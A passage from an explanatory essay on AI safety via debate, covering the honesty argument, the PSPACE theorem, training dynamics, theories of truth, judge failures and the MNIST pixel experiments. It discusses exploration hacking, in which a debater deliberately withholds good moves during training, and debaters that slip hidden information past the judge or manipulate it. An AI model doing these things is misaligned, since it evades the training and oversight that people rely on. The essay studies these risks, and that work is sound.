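3. At a Nash equilibrium both debaters make their best replies, so both tell the truth.
4. Self play brings the debaters close to a Nash equilibrium and keeps them there.
5. Debaters close to an equilibrium are almost as honest as debaters who have reached one.
6. Debaters trained by self play will therefore be honest.

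The first three steps concern perfect players, and the rest concern training. Irving and colleagues also hope that debaters at equilibrium will be about as strong as AI systems trained with no safety measures. Their strength affects whether anyone would use debate, but not whether the debaters are honest.

### A game with two moves

A small example shows what the central claim must mean for the argument to work. Alice answers a question, Bob makes one reply, and the judge picks a winner. If Alice tells the truth, she wins with probability 0.6 against Bob's best reply. If she lies, Bob can either expose the lie and win with probability 0.9, or raise a weak objection and win with probability 0.3.

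| Alice's answer | Bob's reply | Chance that Alice wins |
|---|---|---|
| True | His best reply | 0.6 |
| False | Exposes the lie | 0.1 |
| False | Weak objection | 0.7 |

Bob wants to win, so if Alice lies, he exposes the lie, which leaves her with a 0.1 chance of winning. She has a better chance if she tells the truth.

Now suppose the judge finds the exposing reply hard to follow, so that it beats the lie with probability 0.35 instead of 0.9. It is still Bob's better reply, but the lie now wins with probability 0.65, so Alice should lie. Bob is just as clever and his reply is just as correct, but this one change in how the judge decides means that training now teaches Alice to lie instead of to be honest. Because a truthful Alice loses 40% of the time, she does better by lying whenever Bob's best reply beats the lie with probability below 0.4.

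The tipping point also depends on how well the truth survives attack. If Bob's best reply beat the true answer 95% of the time and the lie 90% of the time, Alice would prefer to lie. For honesty to win, the true answer to each question must do better against Bob's best reply than any false answer does against his best reply to it, which is a stronger claim than that every lie has a refutation.

*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) gives a reason to doubt that honesty wins under optimal play. Some positions may be harder to defend for reasons unrelated to their truth, perhaps because the arguments for them have more parts. To show that a bridge is safe, an engineer might have to defend a hundred measurements, while an opponent needs to cast doubt on only one. If such differences are large, the honest debater will lose some debates even when both sides play perfectly.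 The overview treats the matter as very open and suggests that careful rules, such as letting debaters cross-examine each other, might help.

### Counting the primes up to 16

For some questions, honesty provably wins. Irving and colleagues use the example of counting primes. Suppose the question is how many primes there are up to 16, and the judge has time to do some addition and check one number. The correct answer is six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13), but Alice claims seven.

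Bob asks Alice to split the range in half and say how many primes each half contains. Her two numbers have to add up to seven, so at least one is wrong. Bob points to a wrong one, and Alice has to split that half in the same way.

| Range | True count | Alice's count | How Alice splits it | Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 6 | 7 | 4 in 1–8, 3 in 9–16 | 9–16 |
| 9–16 | 2 | 3 | 1 in 9–12, 2 in 13–16 | 13–16 |
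| 13–16 | 1 | 2 | 1 in 13–14, 1 in 15–16 | 15–16 |
| 15–16 | 0 | 1 | 15 is prime, 16 is not | 15 |

After four halvings, only the number 15 is left. The judge sees that it is 3 times 5, so Bob wins. Alice could have counted the extra prime in another part of the range, but Bob would have disputed that part instead. If she had said six and split the range truthfully, every count Bob disputed would have been correct and he would have lost the final check, so her best opening is the true count.

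Doubling the range adds only one more halving. For the numbers up to 2^100 (about 10^30), the debate takes 100 halvings, and the judge still checks a single number. The fastest counting method that Irving and colleagues cite would take roughly 2^50 steps, or about a quadrillion.

The example works so well partly because counts can be added. Irving and colleagues say that splitting an argument this way works perfectly when the parts combine through a simple operation such as addition, but that it's unclear whether it works in general. The reasons for and against taking a job, for instance, don't add up to a total the judge can check.

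Bob has to know which half is wrong, as with any argument that the debaters split in half. He can count up to 16 himself, but he may be no better than the judge at counting up to 2^100.

### The theorem

Irving and colleagues prove a general version of this result. It concerns PSPACE, the set of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve with an amount of memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, however long the computation takes. PSPACE includes finding the best move in a version of Go with a limited number of turns, and simulating a physical process for an enormous number of steps. The theorem is that for any problem in PSPACE, we can choose a fast judge so that optimal play in a debate gives the correct answer. ("Fast" means that the judge's running time is limited in the same way as the memory, and so is the number of statements.)

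To see why, write H for the judge's rule, q for the question, and x and y for the debaters' statements. Suppose Alice argues for "yes" and Bob for "no". If Alice speaks once and Bob replies once, Alice can win exactly when

∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1.

Alice can force a win in a two-statement debate if there is some statement x such that, whatever Bob's reply y, the judge says yes. Each further statement adds another "there is" for Alice or another "for all" for Bob. According to a standard textbook result, we can write every PSPACE problem as a chain of this kind. In a debate, Alice chooses the statement at each "there is" and Bob at each "for all", so whoever is right has a winning strategy. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) traces the basic idea to work by Chandra and colleagues in 1981 on a theoretical machine that alternates between the two kinds of choice.

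The theorem assumes that:

- the judge never makes a mistake;
- both debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly;
- the problem is a precise one with a definite answer;
- somebody has chosen the judge's rule to suit the problem.

The last assumption, that the judge's method fits the question, is easy to miss. In the prime debate, we picked a judge who checks sums and then tests one number. We don't get to pick a human judge's habits and beliefs, and no theorem guarantees that those habits fit the question.

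Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy and don't expect practical machine learning to solve everything in PSPACE. They draw the more limited lesson that a weak judge need not limit how strong a system people can supervise, as in the prime debate, where the judge could not have done the count.

Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, question whether the theorem describes the way an AI system would surpass its judge. They doubt that any physical machine will solve the hardest cases of problems in classes much easier than PSPACE, let alone in PSPACE itself. When an AI system seems to do so, as AlphaFold does in predicting the shapes of proteins, they think it has probably learned something about which cases occur in the world. If they are right, an AI system will mostly surpass its judge in what it has learned, and may not be able to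 break that knowledge into steps the judge can check. Buhl and colleagues raise a similar worry about AI research, where good judgment about which experiment to try may come from having seen many examples.

### When honest debaters run out of turns

Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, drop the assumption that a debate can be as long as necessary. In their model, the world is a long list of facts, and the debaters know all of them. After giving their answers, the debaters take turns revealing one fact at a time. They can choose which facts to reveal but can't lie about them. The judge knows in advance how likely each fact is and updates correctly on everything it hears. The debate ends after a fixed number of turns, and the debater whose answer is closer to the judge's final belief wins. Kovařík and Carey call a debate "truth promoting" if every optimal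 strategy leads to the correct answer.

If the answer to a question depends on no more facts than each debater has turns, the debate is truth promoting, because either debater can reveal everything relevant without help. If the answer depends on even one more fact, the outcome can be as wrong as possible.

For example, suppose a building has ten lamps, each equally likely to be on or off, and the question is whether all ten are on. They are. Alice says yes, Bob says no, and each may reveal three facts. Alice shows the judge three lit lamps, and Bob reveals three true but irrelevant facts about the carpet. The judge knows nothing about the other seven lamps and puts the chance that all ten are on at (1/2)^7, or 1 in 128, so Bob wins. With ten facts each, Alice would have shown all the lamps and won.

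This case is less damaging to the 2018 proposal than it looks, partly because the judge treats the revealed facts as if nobody had selected them. A shrewder judge would wonder why Bob, who can see every lamp, never pointed to one that was off. Alice also can't say "all ten are on, and Bob can't name one that isn't", a claim the 2018 game allows and the judge could settle with a single check. Kovařík and Carey regard claims like this as critical to the success of debate and suggest adding them to the model.

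"AI safety via debate" describes two other kinds of question that debate handles badly. If the question is whether the number of lit lamps is odd, the judge learns nothing until it has seen the last lamp, since that lamp could always change the answer. If lamps are usually off, the judge will instead feel sure after every turn that no more lit ones are coming, and change its mind each time one appears. In the second kind, Bob can stall by revealing a fact that seems to ruin Alice's case, so that Alice has to spend a turn revealing another fact that explains it. If each of Bob's facts takes several turns to explain, Alice runs out of time.

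The model works better when each fact is a separate piece of evidence, as when someone weighs the pros and cons of a car. Suppose the judge starts at odds of 1 to 1. Alice has four pieces of evidence that each multiply the odds in her favour by 4, and Bob has one that divides them by 8. All the evidence together gives odds of 32 to 1, so Alice's answer is about 97% likely to be right. After one round, though, the odds are 2 to 1 for Bob. He has no more evidence to present, so the odds move to 2 to 1 for Alice after the second round, 8 to 1 after the third and 32 to 1 after the fourth. A short debate therefore favours the side with the single strongest argument, even if the other side's weaker arguments would outweigh it in a longer one.

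Kovařík and Carey also suggest swapping the order in which the debaters speak, a test that requires no answer key. If this changes the result by a lot, the debate is probably far from the truth. Passing the test is not much reassurance, though, since the judge in the debate about the ten lamps ends at 1 in 128 whoever speaks first.

### Whether training finds the best reply

Lechner and colleagues point out that even if the honest side has a winning strategy, the debaters may not find it. In the version of the two-move game where the exposing reply beats the lie 90% of the time, suppose Bob uses that reply with probability q and otherwise makes the weak objection. Alice's lie then wins with probability 0.7 − 0.6q. Her truthful answer wins with probability 0.6, so she does better by lying whenever q is below 1/6.

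Bob might fall below that threshold because he is weaker than Alice. If he finds the reply one time in ten, the lie wins 64% of the time. Using the same network for both sides reduces this risk, and Irving and colleagues hope that sharing activations would make near-perfect play easier to learn. They add that training must treat the shared activations as fixed, or Alice could learn to change hers to confuse Bob. Sharing does not affect the theorem, because debaters with unlimited computing power can already work out everything they need.

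Bob might also forget how to expose lies once Alice is honest, as in the training cycle that Irving and colleagues describe. Alice would again do better by lying once q fell below one in six. One remedy is to keep older versions of the debaters as opponents, so that Bob continues to face liars. The first version of AlphaGo trained against such a pool, but later versions did not. Irving and colleagues say this remedy sometimes works but is not guaranteed to.

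Training changes a debater a little at a time, so it could also get stuck before Bob has learned the reply. If every small change to his weak objection makes it worse, he may never reach the better reply. The result is a local equilibrium, where neither side gains from a small change. Buhl and colleagues argue that a developer would need evidence that the debaters had also come close to a global equilibrium, where neither side gains much from any change. Their main worry is exploration hacking, in which a model deliberately avoids trying moves that would score well so that training can't reinforce them. For example, Bob might know how to expose a lie but avoid doing so during training.

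A debater that plays against copies of itself wins about half its debates whether both copies are honest or both are lying, so its win rate doesn't show whether it is honest. Buhl and colleagues suggest freezing one debater and continuing to train its opponent against it. If the frozen debater's score hardly falls, that is some evidence that it wasn't holding back. The researchers don't yet know how to guarantee that a model has explored properly.

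Theory about learning to debate has grown since 2018. *Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate* (2023) looks for learning methods that reach an equilibrium in games with too many possible arguments to list. According to Lechner and colleagues, methods of this type guarantee that play averaged over time approaches an equilibrium. Play at any given time can still be far from it. Someone who plays only rock for a month, then only paper for a month, then only scissors for a month has played each a third of the time, which matches the equilibrium strategy, but was easy to beat on any given day. People would use the debater that exists at the end of training, which could be in a dishonest phase.

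Lechner and colleagues studied the learning problem. In their simplest example, the same question comes up repeatedly. Alice chooses an answer, yes or no, and one of two arguments. If she uses the sound argument, the judge reaches the correct answer whatever Bob replies, but if she uses the unsound one, the judge adopts whatever Bob says. Alice doesn't know which argument is sound, so she picks an answer and an argument at random and changes them only when she loses.

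Suppose Bob agrees with Alice every time. In at least a quarter of cases, Alice will start with the wrong answer and the unsound argument, never lose, and stay wrong forever. A standard definition of good play scores a strategy by its worst case, and Bob's worst case is an Alice who always has the right answer and the sound argument. He loses every round to her whatever he does, so all his strategies, including this one, count as equally good. Lechner and colleagues propose scoring Bob only on rounds he could have won. His best strategy is then to object every time, and Alice makes at most 1.5 mistakes on average.

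In an ordinary training run, Bob would probably learn that objecting wins more often than agreeing. The example is therefore more a warning to theorists about how they define good play than a prediction of what trained debaters will do.

They also challenge the adversarial setup by constructing a case in which two opponents, even with the improved scoring, can be wrong in half of all rounds, while two debaters who cooperate to find the truth make at most one mistake. But the cooperating debaters already want the right answer, and debate is meant to produce such systems. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both agents for being honest together but decided against it because nobody can define honesty in advance, so the two agents could agree on a consistent set of lies.

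Li and colleagues try to make honesty easier to learn by changing the rules. In the cake example, taking the larger piece is a dominant strategy for the chooser, meaning it is best however the cutter cuts. Cutting evenly is best for the cutter only if the chooser plays well. If the chooser always took the left-hand piece, the cutter should make that piece tiny.

Li and colleagues designed a debate in which honesty is a dominant strategy for both debaters, Alice and Bob, on every question. Alice breaks her claim into smaller claims. Bob then either shows that a few errors among them would overturn her conclusion, in which case she loses, or picks one of the smaller claims to debate further. An earlier protocol guaranteed only that Bob could beat any dishonest strategy of Alice's, and the strategy he needed could depend on hers in a complicated way. Li and colleagues say that dominant strategies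 are much easier to train for. Their protocol works only for questions that Alice can break down so that a few small errors don't matter.

### Almost optimal play

No practical system will play perfectly, so the argument also depends on debaters being almost honest when they play almost perfectly. Irving and colleagues hope that such debaters, though they may sometimes miss an argument, wouldn't try to mislead, but they admit that this hope is "far from a solid argument".

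The two-move game suggests that how often a nearly optimal debater lies depends on how badly lying loses. Suppose training has brought Alice to within one percentage point of her best possible win rate, 60%. In the original game a lie wins 10% of the time, 50 points less than the truth, so she can be lying in at most 2% of debates. Now suppose the exposing reply beats the lie with probability 0.42. The truth is still optimal, but a lie wins 58% of the time, only two points less, so Alice could lie in half of all debates and still be within one point of the best play. An experiment in which honest debaters win slightly more often than liars therefore gives little assurance that training will produce honest debaters.

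Buhl and colleagues want a proof that debaters near an equilibrium are wrong in no more than a small fraction of cases, and they would use such a system only where that many mistakes can't cause a disaster.

### When both debaters give the same answer

Wei Dai, who writes about AI alignment, asked in an online discussion of the proposal by Irving and colleagues what happens if the argument succeeds. Two honest debaters would usually give the same answer, and it is unclear what they would then debate. The rule that a debater loses by switching its line of argument seems to have no purpose if the two sides agree. He also asked about a debater that honestly changes its mind after hearing the other side.

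Irving replied that if both debaters open with the same true answer, the rest of the game doesn't matter. He said the important questions are what happens when the debaters are close to that point, and whether they would be drawn to tie by giving the same answer even if it was slightly wrong. He shared Dai's dissatisfaction with the existing picture of near-optimal debates, and added that a better picture could lead directly to better instructions for the judge.

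Attractive ties can keep both debaters on a false answer. Suppose both give the same popular misconception as their answer, and a tie gives each an even chance of winning. Bob gains by switching to the truth only if he would then win more than half the time. If the judge also believes the misconception, and Bob could convince them only 45% of the time, he does better to keep the false answer. Neither debater can gain by changing alone, so the shared mistake is a Nash equilibrium, and the judge never hears an argument against it.

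### Honest answers and hidden aims

A debater that always gives the true answer can still choose how to argue for it. Suppose Bob can defend Bali with any of five true arguments, each of which would win. If he always picks the one that mentions a particular airline, he wins the debate without saying anything false, and he also advertises the airline. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) point out in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that a correct verdict doesn't determine which true statements a debater uses, how it frames them, or what order it presents them in.

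In one mathematical version of debate, Alice reports a long series of probabilities and Bob can challenge any that are inaccurate. Since Alice needs to be only approximately accurate, she can shade each report slightly without hurting her chance of winning. This shading can convey information the judge never asked for. Each report reveals very little, but the total can grow in proportion to the number of rounds.

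This weakens the final step of the argument, because training on verdicts can't correct a habit that never makes the debater lose. Holland and colleagues suggest that Bob also check whether Alice's reports lean the same way over many rounds. This check restricts the specific strategy they studied, but it gives the judge more work.

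## The judge's verdict after ideal debate as a definition of the correct answer

The argument that honesty wins assumes that answers are already classified as true or as lies before the debate starts. Irving and colleagues write that they have "no a priori definition of honesty", so this classification isn't available during training, and the only standard of correctness is the judge's verdict.

They never write this standard out as a definition, but their game implies one: the correct answer is the one that wins when both sides play optimally before this judge. To make this precise, let W(a, b) be the probability that a debater who opens with answer a beats one who opens with answer b, if both argue as well as possible afterwards. Then a is correct if

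W(a, b) ≥ 1/2 for every other answer b.

Under this definition, for example, Bali is the correct vacation destination if it wins at least half of its debates against Alaska, Hawaii and everywhere else. The correct answer to the same question can change with the judge, the judge's instructions, or the number of statements the debaters may make.

### Evidence of the truth, or the thing that settles it

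A debate verdict can be evidence about an answer that was already right or wrong, or it can be what makes the answer right. An auction bid can have both roles. The last bid determines a painting's sale price, while a high bid is also evidence that the painting is a genuine Vermeer. If it's a forgery, the bidders were wrong.

Kovařík and Carey's examples of possible debate topics include the solution to a system of equations and which restaurant to visit tonight. The equations have the same solution whoever is judging. Whether the restaurant is open is also a fact, but whether it's the right choice depends partly on what the diner likes, and the diner may be the judge.

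For questions of fact, the safety argument needs the judge's verdict to be evidence of the correct answer, not its definition. If the verdict defined the correct answer, a lie would just be an answer that loses under optimal play, and "honesty wins under optimal play" would mean that winning answers win. That would be true for any judge, even one who always picks the longer answer, and we could not learn from it whether a new medicine is safe. If the verdict is evidence, the central claim is about the world and could be false.

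Training needs a signal that agrees with the truth often enough, not a definition of truth. It is hard to find out how often the signal is right, and *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* proposes testing debate first on questions whose answers the experimenters know and the judge doesn't. But debate is meant for questions whose answers can't be checked any other way, so nobody can measure its accuracy on them.

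Questions about values are harder to sort. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* gives the example of a trust game, in which an investor hands money to a trustee, who decides how much to give back. In one community, the correct choice might be to return at least half. Experimenters could learn this by asking earlier players how much the trustee should return, but not by asking how much most trustees do return. The players' judgments determine the correct answer here, but the experimenters still have to ask for the right judgment.

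People often answer badly because they are biased, short of time or missing facts. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* suggests that the right answer is the one they would give without those limitations, which philosophers call reflective equilibrium. On this view, even a verdict about values is evidence of what the judge would think after unlimited reflection. It's unclear whether reflective equilibrium is well defined for real people. The economist Robert Sugden, whom the article quotes, denies that a human being is a perfectly rational agent trapped inside an error-prone shell. If he is right, removing the errors may not leave a single answer.

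### Older theories of truth as agreement or victory

In 1878, the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce explained truth as the opinion that everyone who investigates is fated to agree on in the end. His investigators have unlimited time and run experiments that can prove them all wrong, whereas a debate has one judge, a fixed number of statements, and rules that limit what the debaters can show the judge. Peirce also thought it was unjustified to assume that enough investigation would fail to recover facts everyone has forgotten. The judge who never sees the coin toss can't expect to learn the result through further investigation, because the debate ends.

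The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas proposed in the 1970s that a claim is true if everyone would accept it in an ideal discussion, where anyone may speak or question anything and only the better argument sways people. Debate meets some of these conditions by giving two equally able sides equal turns. However, Habermas distinguished talking to reach an understanding from talking to get one's way, and debaters are trained only to win. He later concluded that even an ideal discussion could end in agreement on something false, so he dropped the definition for factual questions and kept it for moral ones. The 2018 proposal needs a similar division.

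The Finnish logician Jaakko Hintikka defined truth in terms of winning a game. Take the sentence "Every lock in this building has a key on this ring." One player tries to refute it by choosing a lock, and the other tries to choose a key that opens that lock. The sentence is true if the second player has a winning strategy, meaning a way to win whichever lock the first player picks. The game has the same "for all" and "there is" structure as in the theorem about PSPACE. Because the winning strategy only has to exist, the sentence can be true even when neither player knows which key to choose.

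Hintikka's game ends with a simple sentence, such as "the key turns," that is true or false whatever anybody believes, while a debate ends with the judge deciding whether such a sentence is true. Hintikka's game extends truth from simple sentences to complicated ones, and the simple ones must already be true or false. A judge who is reliable about the simple statements at the end of a debate could therefore be enough, as in the prime-counting debate, but Hintikka's game doesn't make the judge reliable.

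The German logician Paul Lorenzen designed dialogue games in which the players don't check facts against the world. A proponent defends a statement against an opponent, and may assert a simple fact only if the opponent has already asserted it. Suppose the statement is "If it's raining and cold, then it's cold." The opponent attacks it by granting that it's raining and cold. The proponent asks for the second half, the opponent has to say "it's cold", and the proponent repeats it and wins. If the proponent can always win, the statement is valid, meaning true by logic alone.

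Players in Lorenzen's game don't need to check facts about the world, so the game can't show that it's cold outside. The same limit applies to what a judge can conclude from the debaters' concessions. If both debaters share a false premise, neither will challenge it, and everything the judge derives from it will look well supported.

### Judges who are wrong, divided or undecided

Suppose a patient with flu is judging a debate about whether to take antibiotics, and is certain that antibiotics kill viruses. If no argument can change this belief, "yes" wins under optimal play. Defining the correct answer as the judge's verdict would then make "yes" correct, which is absurd, whereas a verdict treated as evidence would simply be wrong. Irving and colleagues describe how an honest debater could lose this way if their only line of argument needs a premise that both debaters accept but the judge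 doesn't.

How stubborn people are is an empirical question. *Arbiters of Ambivalence* (2025) tested five language models and found that models judging debates tended to keep their initial stance, whichever models were debating. A verdict from such a judge mostly reflects what the judge thought before the debate.

If two judges disagree about antibiotics, at least one of them is mistaken. If one wants a hot vacation and the other a cold one, each verdict can be right for the judge who gave it. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* predicts that some disagreements about values will survive any amount of reflection. It proposes that an AI system recognise these disagreements and either choose an action that is reasonable on both views or leave the matter to further human deliberation. Doing nothing is usually a safe fallback, but not for a driver whose brakes have failed and who has to swerve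 left or right.

Irving and colleagues suggest a majority vote among several judges as one remedy for individual bias. That makes sense when the judges are all trying to get the same fact right. With preferences it can leave the definition with no answer at all:

| Judge | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Alaska | Bali | Hawaii |
| Ben | Bali | Hawaii | Alaska |
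| Cleo | Hawaii | Alaska | Bali |

Each judge ranks the destinations consistently, but two of the three judges prefer Alaska to Bali, two prefer Bali to Hawaii, and two prefer Hawaii to Alaska. Whatever Alice names, Bob can name a place that most of the judges prefer, so no destination wins at least half of its debates against each of the others.

The verdict can also depend on the length of the debate. The correct vacation might be Bali with a limit of ten statements and Alaska with a limit of eleven. Irving and colleagues say that further argument should be unconvincing by the final statement, and that if each new statement still changes the judge's mind, "the model is not working." They propose asking for the judge's opinion at several points in the debate to see whether it is converging.

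This check is useful but has two limitations. The judge stays unsure to the end on the question about an odd number of lit lamps, even though it has an answer. So an unsettled verdict means the debate hasn't found an answer, but one may still exist. The check also misses the patient with flu, whose opinion never changed.

When abramdemski (2020) asked what the judge should do in *How should AI debate be judged?*, Christiano suggested a way to connect short debates to longer ones. If no time is left, the judge makes a best guess from what the debaters said. If there is time for N + 1 more steps and nobody challenges anything, the judge assumes that each debater could have defended every statement in a debate of N steps. Suppose Alice says a long list of numbers adds up to 91 because its halves add up to 50 and 41. If Bob does not challenge this, a judge who can only add two numbers would accept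 91.

This makes the definition recursive, since the verdict for each length depends on the verdict for the next shorter length. Christiano cautioned that the assumption fails early in training, when debaters miss obvious errors. Even late in training, the judge knows only that neither debater expected to gain much from a challenge. He wrote that what the judge can conclude from this was "basically the open research question."

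Barnes and colleagues used physics puzzles for their debates and wanted each to have one clearly right answer. While building the dishonest arguments for several promising puzzles, they found that the question was underspecified and that someone could reasonably argue for a different answer. They hoped to fix these questions by changing the set-up.

*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* describes an informal debate about theoretical computer science in which the judge misunderstood the question and picked the lying debater. The judge may have reasoned quite well about the question as they understood it. The honest debater didn't know what the judge was thinking, so never corrected the mistake, which would have been easy to fix. In the next attempt, the experimenters let a judge ask questions throughout the debate.

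Sometimes the best answer to a question is "it depends what you mean". Language models may not give this answer, since according to *Arbiters of Ambivalence* they don't take a neutral stance unless the prompt offers one. Models that could give nuanced answers when asked directly also lost this ability as judges or debaters. If the format makes the judge choose between two definite answers, the verdict will be definite even when the question has no definite answer.

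### "Better" in place of "true"

In Barnes and Christiano's version of debate, described in *Debate update*, judges decide which of two answers to a question is better, so they don't have to rule on truth. They illustrate the reason with the sentence "The King of France is bald". France has no king, and philosophers have argued for more than a century over whether the sentence is false or neither true nor false. But if Alice answers "yes" to "Is the King of France bald?" and Bob answers "France has no king", the judge can prefer Bob's answer without a theory of what makes sentences true.

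The same rule applies inside the debate. Each debater breaks the problem into smaller questions and answers them, and the opponent may propose a different answer to any of them. An earlier version from Barnes and colleagues had the judge decide whether a claim together with an objection was "more accurate and helpful" than the claim alone.

It is easier to judge which of two answers is better than whether either is true, but the better answer may still be wrong. "Everest is 8,000 metres high" is a better answer than "Everest is 5,000 metres high", though both are wrong. Strong debaters should fix this, because an opponent could beat 8,000 by answering 8,849, but weak debaters may leave the judge with only bad answers to choose from.

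Comparing answers also fails when the answers are probabilities. Suppose a machine part has a 98% chance of passing a test. Alice says 98% and Bob says 99.99%. Bob's answer looks better whenever the part passes, so a debater trained to win as often as possible learns to exaggerate. Barnes and Christiano replace wins with a score that measures how strongly the result favours one debater's probability over the other's. With natural logarithms, Bob gains ln(0.9999/0.98), or about 0.02, when the part passes, and loses ln(0.02/0.0001), or about 5.3, when it fails. He loses about 0.09 per question on average, so a debater does better by giving the honest probability.

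"Better" must also mean better for some purpose. If that purpose is answering the question, the change modestly improves on "the most useful true thing", but the judge may care more about other things.

### A judge who cares about more than the question

In *Optimal play in human-judged Debate usually won’t answer your question*, Joe Collman assumes that the judge chooses a verdict by its consequences. In his example, the question is what 2 + 2 is. Alice answers 4. Bob instead describes a practical step that would make a global catastrophe less likely, and argues convincingly that rewarding him would be best for the world. Collman expects Bob to win, because such a judge is deciding which verdict would do the most good, whatever the instructions say, and perfect debaters can nearly always find something more valuable to say than the answer.

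Bob could say "4" and then describe his plan. But if answers have a length limit, each word he uses for the answer leaves one fewer for the plan, and most questions aren't important enough to justify that.

One commenter replied that the judge has read both answers and can vote for "4" while still using Bob's plan. Collman agrees, but argues that a vote for Bob teaches the system to offer urgent information in future. In his analogy, people in a burning building ask when to have lunch. Alice tells them about the fire, and Bob suggests one o'clock. Few judges would reward Bob, and Collman doubts we'd want to train an AI on the values of those who would.

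The same commenter argued that if choosing non-answers is bad for the system, a rational judge will see that and refuse, and that if the judge doesn't refuse, the real problem is manipulation. Collman replied that non-answers are sometimes the right choice, so a system's ignoring the question isn't a reliable sign that the judge has been manipulated.

Another commenter thought perfect debaters would be more likely to break the judge's mind than to offer useful plans. Collman didn't deny that this could happen, but his argument is meant to apply even if the judge only ever comes to believe true things, because a judge can believe that an answer is correct and still decide that it shouldn't win.

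He considers several fixes:

- Developers could throw away the answer from any debate that a person judges, and show users only answers that a model of the judge has approved. The person could still vote for Bob to influence training.
- They could look for a judge who follows rules whatever the consequences. A debater might talk that judge out of it, and Collman isn't sure we'd want those values behind every answer.
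- An extra agent could argue for sticking to the question. If that argument worked on the judge, an optimal debater would already be answering the question in order to use it.
- They could allow only yes-or-no or multiple-choice answers. Collman thinks this would solve the problem in practice, but the system could no longer point out that a question rests on a mistake.

Collman is more than 99% confident that the problem would appear under optimal play with human judges of this kind, but much less sure when it would appear in real training. He expects debaters to gradually move from clarifying the question to extending it and then ignoring it. He had no experiment to offer and asked readers to suggest one. Experiments that assign each debater one of two fixed answers can't show the effect, because Bob can't propose any other answer.

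The argument counts against the definition without any experiment, because it describes a possible judge before whom "4" loses under optimal play, even though 2 + 2 is still 4. One could instead define the correct answer as the one the judge believes is correct, regardless of which one the judge rewards, but training depends on rewards. Collman does think the problem might fade after training if the debaters know that training has ended, because Bob could no longer argue that a vote for him would improve future answers.

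## Debating about a hidden image, one pixel at a time

Whether honesty wins under optimal play depends on the judge, so one way to test the claim is to choose a judge, have strong debaters argue before it, and count how often the honest debater wins. In 2018 it was hard to find debaters more capable than the judge, because most AI systems were weaker than people. Irving and colleagues instead showed the debaters something the judge couldn't see and limited how much of it they could reveal. They describe this as replacing "thinks better" with "knows more".

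In the proposal's games, the hidden information is a picture. The whole picture stands for a subject too large for a person to take in, and each pixel a debater reveals stands for one point in a conversation.

In the image games, the debaters know more than the judge because they can see the whole image, just as someone who has read a contract knows more about it than someone who hasn't. Showing the judge the image would remove that difference. The proposal also has to work when the judge would understand less even with the same information, as a child would understand less of a proof than a mathematician.

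### Six pixels of a handwritten digit

The first game uses MNIST, a standard collection of small images of handwritten digits, white on black. The judge is a neural network that sees only a few pixels of each image. Before any debates took place, Irving and colleagues trained one judge to name the digit from six non-black pixels picked at random, and another to name it from four. With random pixels, the six-pixel judge was right 59.4% of the time and the four-pixel judge 48.2%, compared with about 10% for blind guessing.

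Both debaters see the full image. The honest debater names the correct digit and the liar names a wrong one. They then take turns revealing non-black pixels, three each in the six-pixel game. Neither can fake a pixel, but the liar can choose pixels that mislead. The judge then compares its scores for the two named digits, and the debater whose digit scores higher wins.

In a game that Irving and colleagues published with their announcement, the image shows a 5 and the liar claims that it's a 6. The liar reveals pixels along the curve at the bottom, which a 6 also has. The honest debater responds by revealing pixels at the top right, where most 6s have nothing, and the judge decides that it's a 5.

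Before each move, a debater uses Monte Carlo tree search, a method that Go programs use to look ahead. It tries 10,000 continuations, checks how the judge would rule on each, and concentrates on the promising ones. Because the debaters are not trained, the experiment estimates what happens under near-optimal play but does not test whether self play would produce debaters that good.

Irving and colleagues also kept the judge fixed during the debates. Training it alongside the debaters would have required the correct answers, and debate is supposed to work without them.

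### What the percentages compare

These are the results in full:

| Pixels | Who moves first | Judge's accuracy with random pixels | Honest debater wins, no precommitment | Honest debater wins, with precommitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Honest debater | 48.2% | 51.0% | 83.8% |
| 4 | Liar | 48.2% | 68.4% | 86.7% |
| 4 | Average | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | Honest debater | 59.4% | 67.4% | 87.4% |
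| 6 | Liar | 59.4% | 81.5% | 90.4% |
| 6 | Average | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

Irving and colleagues report that debate raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels, and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four. The two figures in each pair come from different tasks. With random pixels, the judge picks from all ten digits, while in the debate with precommitment it only chooses between the two digits that the debaters have named.

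The version without precommitment gives a fairer comparison because the judge chooses among all ten digits, as it does with random pixels, and any wrong choice counts as a win for the liar. The honest debater wins 74.4% of the time with six pixels and 59.7% with four, which is 15.0 and 11.5 percentage points above the judge's accuracy with random pixels.

The rest of the improvement comes from making the liar commit to one wrong digit. Without that rule, a liar who has been making a 5 look like a 6 can start making it look like an 8 if the honest debater's pixels rule out a 6. Irving and colleagues consider the version with the rule closer to the debate they propose, and include the other for illustration.

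Moving second is an advantage. If a debater has a plan that wins when it moves first, it can follow the same plan when it moves second by ignoring its opponent's latest pixel on each turn. Without precommitment, the order of play changes the honest debater's win rate by 14.1 points in the six-pixel game and 17.4 points in the four-pixel game. When the honest debater moves first in the four-pixel game, it wins only 51.0% of the time, less than three points better than random pixels. With precommitment, the difference is about three points in both games.

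The precommitment results are corrected for luck. For each image, the debaters play a separate game for each of the nine wrong digits, and the liar wins if any of the nine lies succeeds. Because the search is partly random, the liar has nine chances to win by luck. If each lie had a 2% chance of winning this way, for example, the liar would win about 17% of the time. Irving and colleagues therefore averaged three games for each lie. Without this correction, the honest debater wins 87.7% of the time with six pixels and 83.8% with four.

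### The images on which lying wins

The honest debater wins 88.9% of the six-pixel games with precommitment, and the liar wins the rest. These losses matter more than errors in an ordinary accuracy test, because those errors might be bad luck. Here, both debaters search hard for the best moves, so when the liar wins on an image, usually no choice of pixels would have let the honest debater win.

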